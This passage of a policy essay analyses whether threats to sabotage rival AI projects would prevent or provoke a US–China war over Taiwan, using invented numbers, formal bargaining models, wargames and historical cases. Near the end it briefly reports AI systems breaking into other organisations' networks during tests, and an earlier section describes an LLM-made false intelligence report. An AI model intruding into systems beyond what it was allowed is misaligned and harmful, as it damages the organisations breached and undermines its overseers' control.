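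By the same arithmetic, if new fabs in Arizona reduced the leader's dependence on Taiwan from 8 units a month to 4, a cut-off would leave it with 172 units after a year, a loss of 22 per cent instead of 44. A cut-off would therefore do less damage if China waited until those fabs opened.

Sabotage could also make an attack on Taiwan more useful to China. If saboteurs physically destroyed the 60 units, with explosives or by ruining the chips, the leader could replace them in six months at 10 units a month with Taiwan's fabs running. With Taiwan cut off, it would get only 2 new units a month and need thirty months. The two attacks would be complements, each increasing the value of the other. The substitution claim fits reversible cyberattacks much better than attacks that destroy hardware, because destroyed hardware has to be replaced, mostly from Taiwan.

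### Scenarios in which AI leads to action against Taiwan

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), published by RAND, describes eight possible futures. In one, "Mushroom Cloud Computing", American progress in AI pushes China towards an attack. China sees the growing American lead as a military threat, and American restrictions on chip sales add to its economic troubles. Its leaders fear falling behind permanently and losing power at home. They respond by greatly increasing their efforts to control Taiwan, which may include threats of military action, and the conflict could then escalate out of control.

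Pavel and colleagues compare this with Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941, when Japanese leaders under American economic sanctions preferred war to decline. They acknowledge that China, unlike pre-war Japan, has nuclear weapons and depends heavily on the world economy. They also note that the scenario assumes that controlling a few key points in the AI supply chain is enough to hold a rival back. If it is not, several countries would probably develop AGI, and China would have less reason to fight over Taiwan.

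The scenario is a short written narrative that nobody played out as a wargame. Pavel and colleagues reviewed the literature, drafted possible futures and revised them after 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts. They say they chose outcomes for their potential impact rather than their probability. The scenario shows that specialists can describe a coherent path from American AI to a Taiwan war, but not how likely that path is. Experts on Taiwan or the Chinese leadership might have described it differently.

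RAND has also run exercises with live participants, though the published summary of the most relevant one does not mention Taiwan. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised the American president during a crisis. They first learned from intelligence reports that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. In the next turn, a leading American company announced that it had crossed what it called the AGI threshold and asked the government for support.

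The participants disagreed about how much it would matter if China developed AGI first. Those who believed in a lasting first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive responses. Participants' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China less stable. This supports Burdette and Demelash's view that beliefs about AGI shape the willingness to take risks. But being willing to risk some instability is very different from choosing war, and because the participants were advising an American president, the exercise offers no direct evidence of how Chinese leaders would reason about Taiwan.

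### Separating AI from the claim to the island

Another example with invented numbers shows how much difference sabotage could make when China also has a territorial motive for war. Suppose Chinese leaders put all their gains and losses on one scale, and they would lose 8 in a war over Taiwan. They value sovereignty over the island at 6 and expect a gain of 3 from slowing American AI. The total gain of 9 exceeds the loss, so they go to war.

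If China can also slow American AI by cyberattack, the extra AI gain from invading Taiwan falls from 3 to 1. Some gain remains because the damage from losing the fabs lasts longer. China's total gain from war is now 7, less than the 8 it would lose by fighting, so it does not attack. The substitution claim holds in this case even though AI accounts for only a third of the original motive.

However, sabotage prevents war only if China values sovereignty at between 5 and 7. If the value is below 5, the original AI gain of 3 does not bring the total to 8, so there would have been no war to prevent. If it is above 7, the remaining AI gain of 1 takes the total over 8, and war comes despite the cyberattack option.

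The width of that range equals the amount by which sabotage reduces the AI gain. If Burdette and Demelash are right that the preventive motive is weak, the range is narrow. For example, if the AI gain were 1 and sabotage could remove all of it, the option to sabotage would prevent war only at sovereignty values between 7 and 8. Destructive sabotage could make war more likely, because the United States would then need Taiwan's fabs for replacements and China would gain more by cutting Taiwan off. If this raised the AI gain from 3 to 4, China would go to war at sovereignty values between 4 and 5, where it would otherwise have stayed at peace. These figures leave out any American retaliation for the sabotage.

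China's past restraint roughly indicates where it stands on this scale. McKinney says China has not invaded in 75 years because the costs have outweighed the benefits. For most of that time, AI added nothing to the benefits. In terms of the illustration, China's sovereignty value has been below the cost of war, but nobody knows how far below. If it was only slightly below, a small AI gain could raise the benefits of war above the cost, and a small reduction in that gain could bring them back below it.

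The cost of war has also changed over time. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe a Chinese military that has modernised very quickly and an American public tired of foreign wars, which raises doubts about whether Washington would fight. Xi has ordered his forces to be ready to invade by 2027. On the other hand, China's economy is fragile, and its armed forces have little combat experience and have been through recent corruption scandals. If the cost in the illustration fell from 8 to 6, the original sovereignty value of 6 and the reduced AI gain of 1 would total 7, which exceeds the cost, so the sabotage option would no longer prevent the war. An ordinary shift in the military balance across the strait could therefore cancel any benefit from the option.

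War might also start before AI affects either government's decisions about Taiwan. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online essay, criticises the assumption in most AI forecasts that a conflict with China would be largely about AI. Some forecasters who once expected very rapid AI progress from about 2027 now think superintelligence will most likely arrive in the 2030s. On that schedule, Xi might escalate over Taiwan before either government took superintelligence seriously. The argument is weaker if AI advances faster than those forecasters expect. If it is right, American developers would lose their main source of chips in a war that China started for other reasons, and the option of sabotaging their data centres would not have affected China's decision.

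## Objections that sabotage would add a cause of war

The illustration of China's motives left out how the United States would respond to sabotage. If Chinese hackers disabled American data centres, Washington might retaliate, and the two countries could end up at war even though China chose sabotage to avoid it. Since 2025, critics of MAIM have argued in several forms that sabotage, or the threat of it, creates a new route to war while leaving the old ones in place (the added-trigger objection).

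### Whether the threat would stop anyone

The risk of war depends partly on how well sabotage threats deter. A government doesn't have to carry out a threat that works, but if the threat fails, the government must either act on it or back down.

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubt that sabotage threats would deter a determined state. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that halting AI development has "essentially the same costs" as suffering an attack, because the state loses its programme either way.

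Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, building it costs 20, and the state gets nothing if it stops or if sabotage succeeds. If sabotage succeeds with probability q, going ahead is worth 100(1 − q) − 20 on average. This is positive whenever q is below 80 per cent, so the threat deters the state only if q is higher than that.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), which David Abecassis wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, gives reasons to expect that sabotage would delay an AI project without stopping it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could restart from an earlier saved version. Malware designed to destroy hardware would have to work on different kinds of chips at sites run by different companies, and operators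 could limit the damage by switching off the power.

Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, in which the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both projects slowed but continued. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. The games are a small sample, as he acknowledges, and the players had nothing real to lose. They are evidence against the idea that sabotage would remove the fear of a rival's AI, but also some evidence against the objection that sabotage would add a cause of war, since he describes the mutual sabotage as stable.

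MIRI expects governments that want a stronger threat to look for targets beyond the AI project. Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an unwanted act likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm in response even if the act succeeds. Because sabotage cannot guarantee failure, he thinks governments would gradually turn to punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Strategists generally consider punishment more escalatory than denial.

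Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can be useful even if it does not stop a state from pursuing superintelligence. If rivals threaten only especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, the state has a reason to choose safer ones. This makes deterrence easier in the example. Suppose the state can keep ordinary AI worth 40 by avoiding a recursion, and successful sabotage would destroy that AI too. The threat then deters if sabotage works more than 40 per cent of the time. A narrower attack that ended the recursion but left the ordinary AI intact would be less provocative, but it would also be a weaker deterrent, because it would have to work more than two-thirds of the time.

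### Unclear red lines

A threat aimed only at recursions requires rivals to distinguish a recursion from ordinary AI development, which Wildeford and Delaney doubt they could do in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for a missile launch, which nobody could mistake for normal activity. AI improves gradually, so a leading state could use "salami slicing", advancing in steps too small to justify an attack on their own.

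MIRI uses American policy on Taiwan as an example of deterrence. The United States is vague about what it would do, but the act it wants to prevent, a large-scale Chinese attack, would be obvious. Threatening AI development would be harder to recognize, because a company could use the same systems to write software for customers one month and to design more advanced AI the next. Even developers have trouble predicting what a new model will be able to do, and its abilities can improve after training. A foreign government would have to judge from outside both how the systems were being used and what they could do.

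Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive an attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

The grid example is awkward for MAIM, because Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar American threat as a reason sabotage threats may not be credible. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to consider this before disabling American data centres. If a vague threat protects the power grid, it may also protect the data centres, and China's own threat would then have little credibility. Americans would also notice an attack on the grid immediately, whereas a recursion could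 begin without any change visible from outside the building.

### Acting on poor intelligence

Hendrycks and Khoja expect that, if all other communication fails, a state can use mild sabotage to signal that a rival has crossed a line. This assumes the saboteur has correctly understood what the rival is doing. Rehman and his colleagues fear that poor intelligence will lead governments to attack too early. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats their prediction of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's laboratories with near paranoia. He adds that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could then block an attack. Its rival would therefore have a reason to strike early, when the evidence was weakest.

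Jason Ross Arnold's commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, describes a case in which a state starts hiding its most advanced work and its rival wrongly concludes that a particular data centre is training the new system. The rival considers firing missiles at the building to uphold deterrence.

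A false report about China can lead American forces to prepare a military operation, as one did in the spring of 2026. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that placed components of a nuclear weapons programme on a Chinese ship in the Middle East (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). According to Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command had prepared the report with a large language model. American forces prepared to intercept the ship but called off the operation after officials found that the AI had misidentified the cargo (The Straits Times, 2026, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*).

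The story comes from four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". That claim is hard to assess because nobody knows how China would have reacted to the boarding of one ship. The episode did not involve AI sabotage, but it is relevant because a single analyst's mistake led to preparations to use force against a nuclear power. Officials caught the error in time, but a claim about a ship's cargo is easier to check than a claim about what software is running inside a Chinese data centre.

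### When only missiles remain

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that better security would leave only missile threats. This could happen even if some AI projects remained insecure. If one rival cannot break in, or cannot do enough damage once inside, it may see missiles as its only option. They expect large projects to use many AI systems to find and fix flaws in their own software, which could keep out even well-funded state hackers. They also point out that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare, even in wars involving the leading cyber powers.

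Missiles would be a poor replacement for hacking. Delaney says that China apparently has no long-range missile that Americans would recognise as non-nuclear if it were fired at the United States, so they might mistake a strike on a data centre for the start of a nuclear war. Mazarr thinks that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If so, the threat may not be believed, because carrying it out would be too dangerous.

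Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid the problem by not hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. But AI companies have reasons unrelated to China to improve their security, such as keeping out thieves and terrorists. Security strong enough to do that might also keep out some foreign governments.

Mazarr recommends almost the opposite of MAIM. He wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI, while the United States hides, disperses and hardens its own. He argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, but that MAIM relies on the constant threat of a first strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making AI more resilient to deter conflict over it.

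Whether hardening makes war less likely depends on how suddenly one country could pull ahead. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single advance would leave a rival facing defeat. A lagging state would then have little reason to attack, and strong defences would discourage it further. If a recursion gave one country a large lead within months, the same defences would leave its rival to choose between accepting defeat and starting a war, the position Hendrycks and Khoja fear Russia could face. The promises Mazarr proposes would also be subject to Fearon's commitment problem, and Mazarr concedes that they would not be enough on their own because the two governments trust each other too little.

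### Whether the AI race or MAIM is to blame

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that bad intelligence and sudden advances in AI make conflict more likely, but deny that these problems are specific to MAIM. Their reply is convincing for these dangers, which would exist even if neither government had ever heard of MAIM. Intelligence agencies would still spy on foreign AI projects and military hackers would still prepare attacks on them, because, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, that is already their job. A frightened government could still attack because of a false report.

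It is less convincing on international norms. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments now regard AI training as legitimate and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable, which gives AI projects some protection. Hendrycks and Khoja expect and want norms to become more accepting of disruption, so that states can justify it at home and abroad. If that happened, governments would find it easier to order sabotage, including when their evidence is weak.

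Critics and proponents of sabotage threats also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja apply the same words to the pursuit of dominance and regard sabotage as self-defence. American and Chinese leaders could disagree in the same way. After an exchange of sabotage, both governments might believe they were defending themselves, which would make each more likely to retaliate.

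MAIM may also spread the fear it is supposed to manage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that it works only if both governments already believe that advanced AI is either extremely dangerous or decisive. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should try to make China more concerned about racing to superintelligence. But according to most of the reports Mazarr has seen, Chinese experts do not currently foresee a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. If China came to expect one, it would take sabotage threats more seriously, but it would also have a motive for preventive war. MAIM's defenders can answer that China will become alarmed anyway as AI improves.

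Whether MAIM would make war more likely therefore depends on what would happen without it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI compare the risk of war in four possible futures. They judge it low if countries agree to halt dangerous AI development, medium if governments continue to regulate AI lightly, and high both in a race led by the US government and under mutual threats of sabotage. On these ratings, sabotage threats are no worse than a race but more dangerous than today's light regulation, which Barnett and Scher do not expect to last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot tell whether racing or deterrence carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is strongest if an all-out race is inevitable.

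### How sabotage could spread to Taiwan

Retaliation for sabotage could draw in Taiwan. China might respond to an American attack on its data centres by blockading the island, and Beijing might consider a short blockade proportionate. The United States might respond to Chinese sabotage by sending Taiwan more weapons. Beijing would see this as a challenge to its claim to the island, even though Washington would see it as a response short of force.

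Governments could also mistake sabotage of AI for preparation to invade Taiwan. Delaney lists cutting fibre-optic cables and damaging grid connections among the ways China might covertly attack American data centres. China might do the same to slow an American response before an invasion. Officials who discovered such damage in a quiet month might suspect a campaign against AI, but during large Chinese exercises near the island they would have to consider an invasion. If they sent warships as a precaution, Chinese commanders might conclude that the United States was about to intervene. Either side might then strike first to prevent an attack the other had never planned.

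Chip supply could also become a target because it is easier to monitor than AI research. To make red lines clearer, MIRI suggests drawing them much earlier, for example at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. But most of the fabs that supply American AI are in Taiwan, so China would be attacking the island if it enforced such a line by sabotage or missiles. The United States and China could avoid this by negotiating the limit. Barnett and Scher mention dismantling chip factories by agreement, as navies once scrapped warships under treaty.

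Conversely, a war that China hoped to keep near Taiwan could spread to Virginia, because attacks on American soil would, as Delaney remarks, seem "less outlandish" once fighting over the island had begun. Preparing for MAIM would make this easier, since a government that had placed malware in its rival's data centres to deter a recursion would have it ready to use in any other crisis.

Delaney's estimates suggest a chance of roughly 17 per cent that China sabotages American AI and the United States refuses to back down. His first two probabilities, 70 and 60 per cent, multiply to a 42 per cent chance that China comes to fear disempowerment and then carries out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months. Subtracting the 25 per cent chance that this happens and the United States backs down leaves about 17 per cent. Refusal does not have to mean war, because American developers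 might carry on in better-protected buildings. The 17 per cent figure may also be too high, since Delaney notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected a strong American response.

In 2026 AI systems also broke into other organisations' computers without orders from any government. Biddle reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their systems had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during internal tests. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), an opinion article by Cory Alpert, describes an OpenAI model's intrusion into Australian government servers and warns of hostile acts with no political decision behind them. MAIM would make such accidents more dangerous between rivals. If governments treat minor sabotage as a message, China could mistake an intrusion by a stray American AI agent for a warning from Washington. Hendrycks and Khoja say that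 MAIM does not depend on identifying the saboteur, which may be true of deterrence, but a government has to know who attacked it to avoid retaliating against the wrong country.

### A break-even calculation

Sabotage threats could prevent some wars and cause others, so what matters is the balance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of preventive war is 4 per cent a year without sabotage threats. With them it falls to 1 per cent, but the two countries exchange sabotage in 20 per cent of years. If a share s of these exchanges leads to war, the total risk is about

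1% + 20% × s

This equals the original 4 per cent when s is 15 per cent. The threats lower the overall chance of war if fewer than 15 per cent of exchanges lead to war, and raise it if more do.

The break-even share is the reduction in the yearly risk of preventive war divided by the yearly chance of an exchange. If Burdette and Demelash are right that preventive war is unlikely, the reduction is small. For example, if the yearly risk fell from 1 per cent to 0.25 per cent, the break-even share would be only 3.75 per cent. More frequent exchanges also lower the share. If the two countries sabotaged each other in half of all years, the threats in the first example would raise the overall risk of war once more than 6 per cent of exchanges led to war.

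Nobody knows what share of sabotage exchanges would end in war. Delaney estimates that the United States would refuse to back down in 40 per cent of cases, so the share would reach 15 per cent if three in every eight refusals led to war. But his estimate is for sabotage severe enough to delay AI by six months, and most exchanges might be milder. In the exercises that Abecassis describes, covert sabotage was common and did not upset the balance between the two sides. This suggests that the share would be low, but also that exchanges would be frequent.

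The balance could be different for Taiwan. Suppose only a third of preventive wars would be fought over the island, but two-thirds of the wars that grew out of sabotage would spread there, because of its chip factories and its closeness to China. The table shows the yearly risk in each case.

| Share of exchanges that lead to war | Total risk of war | Risk of war involving Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| No sabotage threats | 4% | 1.3% |
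| 5% | 2% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 3% | 1.7% |
| 15% | 4% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 6% | 3.7% |

For Taiwan, the break-even share is only 7.5 per cent. If 10 per cent of exchanges led to war, sabotage threats would make a war between the United States and China less likely overall but a war involving Taiwan more likely.

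## A formal model of limited attacks and preventive war

The break-even calculation relied on an unexplained assumption that sabotage threats would cut the risk of preventive war. Peter Schram's models of hassling, or limited attacks that weaken a rising rival, provide a reason for it. *Hassling* (Schram, 2021) shows that such attacks can avert a preventive war when the rising state rules out a peaceful bargain. But *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram, 2020), a working paper, shows that a state that gets better at hassling can end up worse off, and sometimes at war. The Journal of Politics published this work in 2022 as *When Capabilities Backfire*.

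Neither model is about AI. In the Taiwan case, the United States would be the rising state, China the defender, and Chinese sabotage of American AI the hassling.

### How hassling can prevent a war

The working paper has the simpler version of the model. A rising state and a defender divide something worth 1. The rising state would win a war today with probability p. It can invest in a rise of size t, which would lift its chance of winning a later war to p + t. The defender sees the investment and can go to war before the rise takes effect, accept the rise, or hassle by an amount h, which lowers the rising state's later chance of winning to p + t − h. Hassling can cancel the rise but cannot push the rising state below its original strength.

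War reduces the rising state's payoff by wA and the defender's by wD. Hassling at level h reduces the defender's payoff by h²/F, where F is the defender's capability. Because h is squared, the loss is small at low levels of hassling, and each further increase adds more to it. A higher F reduces the loss from any given level of hassling.

If the defender does not go to war, it offers the rising state just enough to keep it from fighting later, which is p + t − h − wA. The defender keeps the rest, less what it spent on hassling:

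1 − (p + t − h − wA) − h²/F

Hassling therefore adds h − h²/F to the defender's payoff. This is greatest at h = F/2, where it equals F/4. An immediate war would give the defender 1 − p − wD. Comparing the two payoffs shows that the defender goes to war only if

t > wA + wD + F/4

The more capable the defender is at hassling, the larger the rise it will tolerate.

Suppose p is 0.5, war costs each side 0.1, and the rise is 0.25. A defender that cannot hassle (F = 0) tolerates a rise of at most 0.2. If it accepted 0.25, it would have to give the rising state 0.65, leaving itself 0.35. War would give the defender 0.4, so it fights.

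If F is 0.4, the threshold goes up to 0.3 and the same rise no longer leads to war. The defender hassles by 0.2, at a cost of 0.1, which leaves the rising state with a net rise of 0.05. Each side, including the one sabotaged, ends up with 0.45, compared with 0.4 in a war.

This is the clearest form of the substitution claim. The same arithmetic supports Hendrycks and Khoja's worry about hardened AI projects. If better security cut F from 0.4 to 0.1, the threshold would drop to 0.225, so the rise of 0.25 would lead to war again.

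However, hassling prevents a war here only because the size of the rise is fixed. If the rising state could choose a smaller rise, it would stop at 0.2, and the defender would accept that without sabotage. An intelligence recursion might be a jump that nobody can make smaller, but ordinary AI progress comes in smaller steps, and a government that wanted to reassure its rival could slow it down.

In this example, the largest possible rise is 0.5, which makes later victory certain. If the two sides' war costs add up to more than 0.5, the defender never starts a war, whether or not it can hassle. A war between nuclear powers could easily cost that much.

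*Hassling as Money Burning* (Liu 2021) gives a different reason to expect limited attacks to help prevent war, based on hassling that would continue even after a major war. Such hassling would leave the victor with less, so the declining state would have less to gain by starting the war. This would reduce China's incentive for war only if the lasting damage fell on something it hoped to win, such as the fabs.

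In the conference paper *Putting Yourself Out There*, Schram and Yoder study a defender that does not know how hostile the rising state is. If the defender can respond in limited ways, it can answer a small provocation with a small response, which lets a rising state with modest aims prove them by holding back. An American decision not to start a recursion might reassure China in this way if China could observe it.

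### How better hassling can cause one

So far the model has assumed that the rising state knows exactly what the defender can do. In practice, rivals see a defender's past operations and announced weapons but do not know every tool it has or how willing it is to use them. In Schram's working paper, the rising state therefore has to choose t knowing how common weak and strong hasslers are, but not which type it faces.

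In this example, p stays at 0.5 and the war costs at 0.1 each, while 20 per cent of defenders are weak hasslers and 80 per cent are strong. F is initially 0.1 for the weak type and 0.2 for the strong, which puts their war thresholds at 0.225 and 0.25. The rising state can sensibly either stop at the lower threshold and avoid war, or go up to the higher one and fight if the defender is weak. The table gives its payoffs, first with these values of F and then with both doubled.

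| Capability F (weak, strong) | Rise | Payoff against weak type | Payoff against strong type | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.225 | 0.575 | 0.525 | **0.535** |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.4 (war) | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 0.2, 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 0.2, 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 (war) | 0.5 | **0.48** |

With the original capabilities, the rising state does best by stopping at 0.225, and there is no war. After the doubling, it does best by choosing 0.3. The weak type then fights, so the chance of war rises from zero to 20 per cent.

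Schram calls this mechanism emboldening. Before the doubling, going up to the higher threshold gained the rising state 0.025 against a strong defender and lost it 0.175 against a weak one, so it gained on average only if fewer than one defender in eight was weak. After the doubling, the gain is 0.05 and the loss is 0.15, so the rising state gains on average if fewer than one in four is weak.

The improvement helps nobody. The strong defender's payoff falls from 0.425 to 0.4, the weak defender's stays at 0.4, and the rising state's average payoff falls from 0.535 to 0.48.

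The result is sensitive to the numbers. If each side lost 0.15 from war instead of 0.1, the rising state would again avoid it, even with doubled capabilities. The gap between the two types matters more than the level of capability. If the weak type had also improved to 0.4, no defender would fight at a rise of 0.3. Emboldening is therefore most dangerous when a state is known to be generally good at sabotage but might, for reasons its rival cannot see, be unable or unwilling to use it this time.

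Better hassling can also hurt the defender without causing a war. A defender that is strong at hassling benefits when the rising state fears it is weak, because the rising state then limits its rise to avoid provoking a war. Suppose the weak type's hassling capability increases from 0.1 to 0.2 and the strong type's from 0.2 to 0.25. The two types are now similar, so the rising state has less reason for caution. It increases its rise from 0.225 to 0.25, and the strong defender's payoff falls from 0.425 to about 0.41. Schram calls this the predictability mechanism. He sees it in the Cold War, when each superpower could expect the other to arm rebels, rather than go to war, in response to a grab for influence.

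Schram proves that better hassling can harm the defender in this model only through emboldening or predictability. By harm he means that no type of defender gains and at least one loses. He also finds that an improvement the rival does not know about never hurts the defender. This second result offers little help to MAIM, which relies on deterrence, because a secret capability cannot deter anyone.

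Schram's rule of thumb for avoiding the problem is to invest in tools that are useful in war as well as for hassling. These raise the defender's payoff from war, so at least the weak type gains. But the rule is less reliable for preventing war than for protecting the defender's payoffs. If the doubling in the example also cut the defender's war cost from 0.1 to 0.09, the weak type would be slightly better off, but the rising state would still take the gamble and the chance of war would still be 20 per cent.

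In older models, a state that secretly knows it is strong in war is always at least as likely to fight as a weaker one. In *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options*, Kenkel and Schram (2023) show that this can reverse when the same secret strength also makes limited attacks, or "hassling", more effective. They count cyber weapons among the tools useful for both war and hassling. In one of their examples, the weak defender fights because its payoff is 0.1 from war and 0.05 from hassling, while the strong defender hassles because its payoff is 0.2 from war and 0.3 from hassling.

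The opposite happens when a leader's private reason for wanting war makes limited action less attractive. Kenkel and Schram give the example of a government that expects a war to rally the public behind it. Taking Taiwan might win Chinese leaders such support, but a covert cyberattack on a data centre in Virginia would not, because few people in China would hear of it.

### Syria in 2007 and Iraq before 2003

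Israel discovered in 2006 that Syria was building a nuclear reactor, and Israeli officials privately saw a nuclear-armed Syria as an "existential threat". The following year Israel disabled Syrian air defences with an electronic attack and destroyed the reactor from the air. Syria did not strike back, and there was no war. Schram treats the raid as hassling because it set back the nuclear programme without removing the government that might restart it.

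The raid also shows how a capability can be partly public and partly hidden. Syrian leaders knew that Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but they probably did not know that Israel could blind their radar. Schram still considers the episode a kind of deterrence failure, since Israel would have preferred that Syria never start building.

If Israel would have invaded Syria without the option of a raid, the case is evidence that limited force can replace war. But Israel might instead have lived with the reactor. Syria had also concentrated the danger in one building, whereas American AI runs in many data centres.

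Schram's other examples of hassling in the 2021 article are American operations against Iraq from 1991 to 2003 and Russian operations in Ukraine from 2014. Both hassling states eventually launched full-scale invasions, in 2003 and 2022, so limited force at best postponed those wars.

Iraq is also Schram's main example of emboldening. In December 1998, after Iraq had turned away United Nations weapons inspectors, the United States bombed Iraqi weapons facilities for four days in Operation Desert Fox. Saddam Hussein still kept the inspectors out. He was not building the weapons that Washington suspected, so Schram counts the obstruction as the rise, because it hid Iraq's military weaknesses from its enemies and was visible to everyone.

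Schram argues that Saddam learned from Desert Fox to expect another round of bombing at worst. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that Iraq could have absorbed another American strike, and that he had worried more about Iran learning of Iraq's weaknesses. Recordings made before the invasion support this account. In one, an adviser predicts that the Americans will use air strikes instead of troops because of their experience in Somalia. Schram suggests that if the United States had been worse at precision bombing, Saddam might have feared an invasion more and opened his sites to inspectors.

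Schram concedes that nobody can know how Saddam would have behaved in that case. Saddam said he kept inspectors out mainly because he feared Iran, and he would have had that reason however the United States fought. Iraq did readmit inspectors in November 2002, when an invasion looked likely. This did not prevent the invasion, but it fits the idea that Saddam took the threat of war more seriously than the threat of bombing.

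An American government could make a similar mistake about China. If Chinese hackers had repeatedly disrupted AI projects and never done anything worse, officials in Washington might expect a recursion to provoke only more sabotage, and go ahead with one. They would be wrong if China considered sabotage inadequate this time and moved against Taiwan.

### A laboratory test of preventive war

Experiments can vary one condition at a time and so test what would have happened otherwise, which historical cases don't allow. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had 470 participants at a university in Nanjing play a bargaining game for money over 20 rounds. Each round paired a rising player with a declining one for up to two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. The rising player made an offer, and the declining player either accepted it or fought. A fight ended the round. Both players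 paid 5 tokens, and the winner took the full 20 tokens for both stages.

In the baseline version, the declining player had an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight in the first stage but only a 30 per cent chance in the second. Fighting in the first stage was worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens on average. The rising player could hand over at most 10 tokens in that stage, and any promise about the second stage was unenforceable. In theory, the declining player should therefore always have fought in the first stage. The table shows how often it did so in the baseline and in six variations.

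| Version of the game | Theory predicts | First-stage wars |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | War | 56.6% |
| Declining player's first-stage chance of winning cut to 70% | Peace | 41.0% |
| Rising player's promises binding | Peace | 44.3% |
| Players exchange messages before each round | War | 28.9% |
| Same pair plays all 20 rounds | War | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens each | Peace | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token each | War | 71.8% |

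The theory correctly predicts the direction of the effects of power and cost, but players did not follow it closely. Many declining players kept the peace when they should have fought, and many others fought when peace would have earned them more. Non-binding messages cut the war rate by almost half. Pairs that talked seem to have often settled on an even split of the total. When fighting cost 9 tokens and the rising player offered the full 10 in the first stage, the war rate was only 7.8 per cent.

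None of the versions let the declining player make a limited attack, so the experiment does not test Schram's claim directly. The comparison between the first two rows comes closest. In Schram's model, hassling prevents war by making a peaceful outcome worth slightly more to the defender than fighting. Cutting the chance of winning to 70 per cent also made peace slightly better than war, but by reducing the value of an immediate war from 11 tokens to 9. The war rate should have fallen to zero, but it fell by only about a quarter. If governments behaved like these players, sabotage that made peace only slightly better than war would prevent some preventive wars, but many would still happen.

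Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that students playing for a few dollars are a poor guide to leaders deciding on a war that could turn nuclear. Two of these researchers, Dong and Huang, have since planned a closer test. *Pre-Analysis Plan* (Dong and Huang, 2026) describes a game in which the declining player can use sanctions to reduce the power shift. They expect weak sanctions to leave the risk of war in place and severe ones to prevent it.

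### What the model leaves out about Taiwan

In Schram's model, two states divide one good, and everything they want depends on relative power. But China also wants Taiwan for its own sake. If a war would bring the defender an extra benefit s that no bargain over AI could provide, the war threshold falls by s. In the first example, with F at 0.4, the defender tolerated a rise of up to 0.3, so a rise of 0.25 led to peace. If s is more than 0.05, the same rise leads to war, even though the defender could hassle instead.

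In the model, war also stops the rise completely, because the defender attacks before the investment pays off. But a war over Taiwan would leave American data centres running.

Schram assumes that the defender observes the rise accurately. He defends this assumption by pointing out that states that attacked nuclear programmes knew enough about them to choose their targets, as with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. If China misjudged what American AI could do and mistook a rise of 0.25 for one of 0.35, it would go to war even with F at 0.4. Kenkel and Schram list imperfect observation and difficulty in identifying an attacker as topics for future models.

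In the model, hassling also never leads to war by accident. If it did so 10 per cent of the time, the defender would then fight a later war on top of the losses it had already taken from hassling. In the first example, hassling would still be worth 0.43 to the defender, against 0.4 for immediate war, and the chance of war would fall from 100 to 10 per cent.

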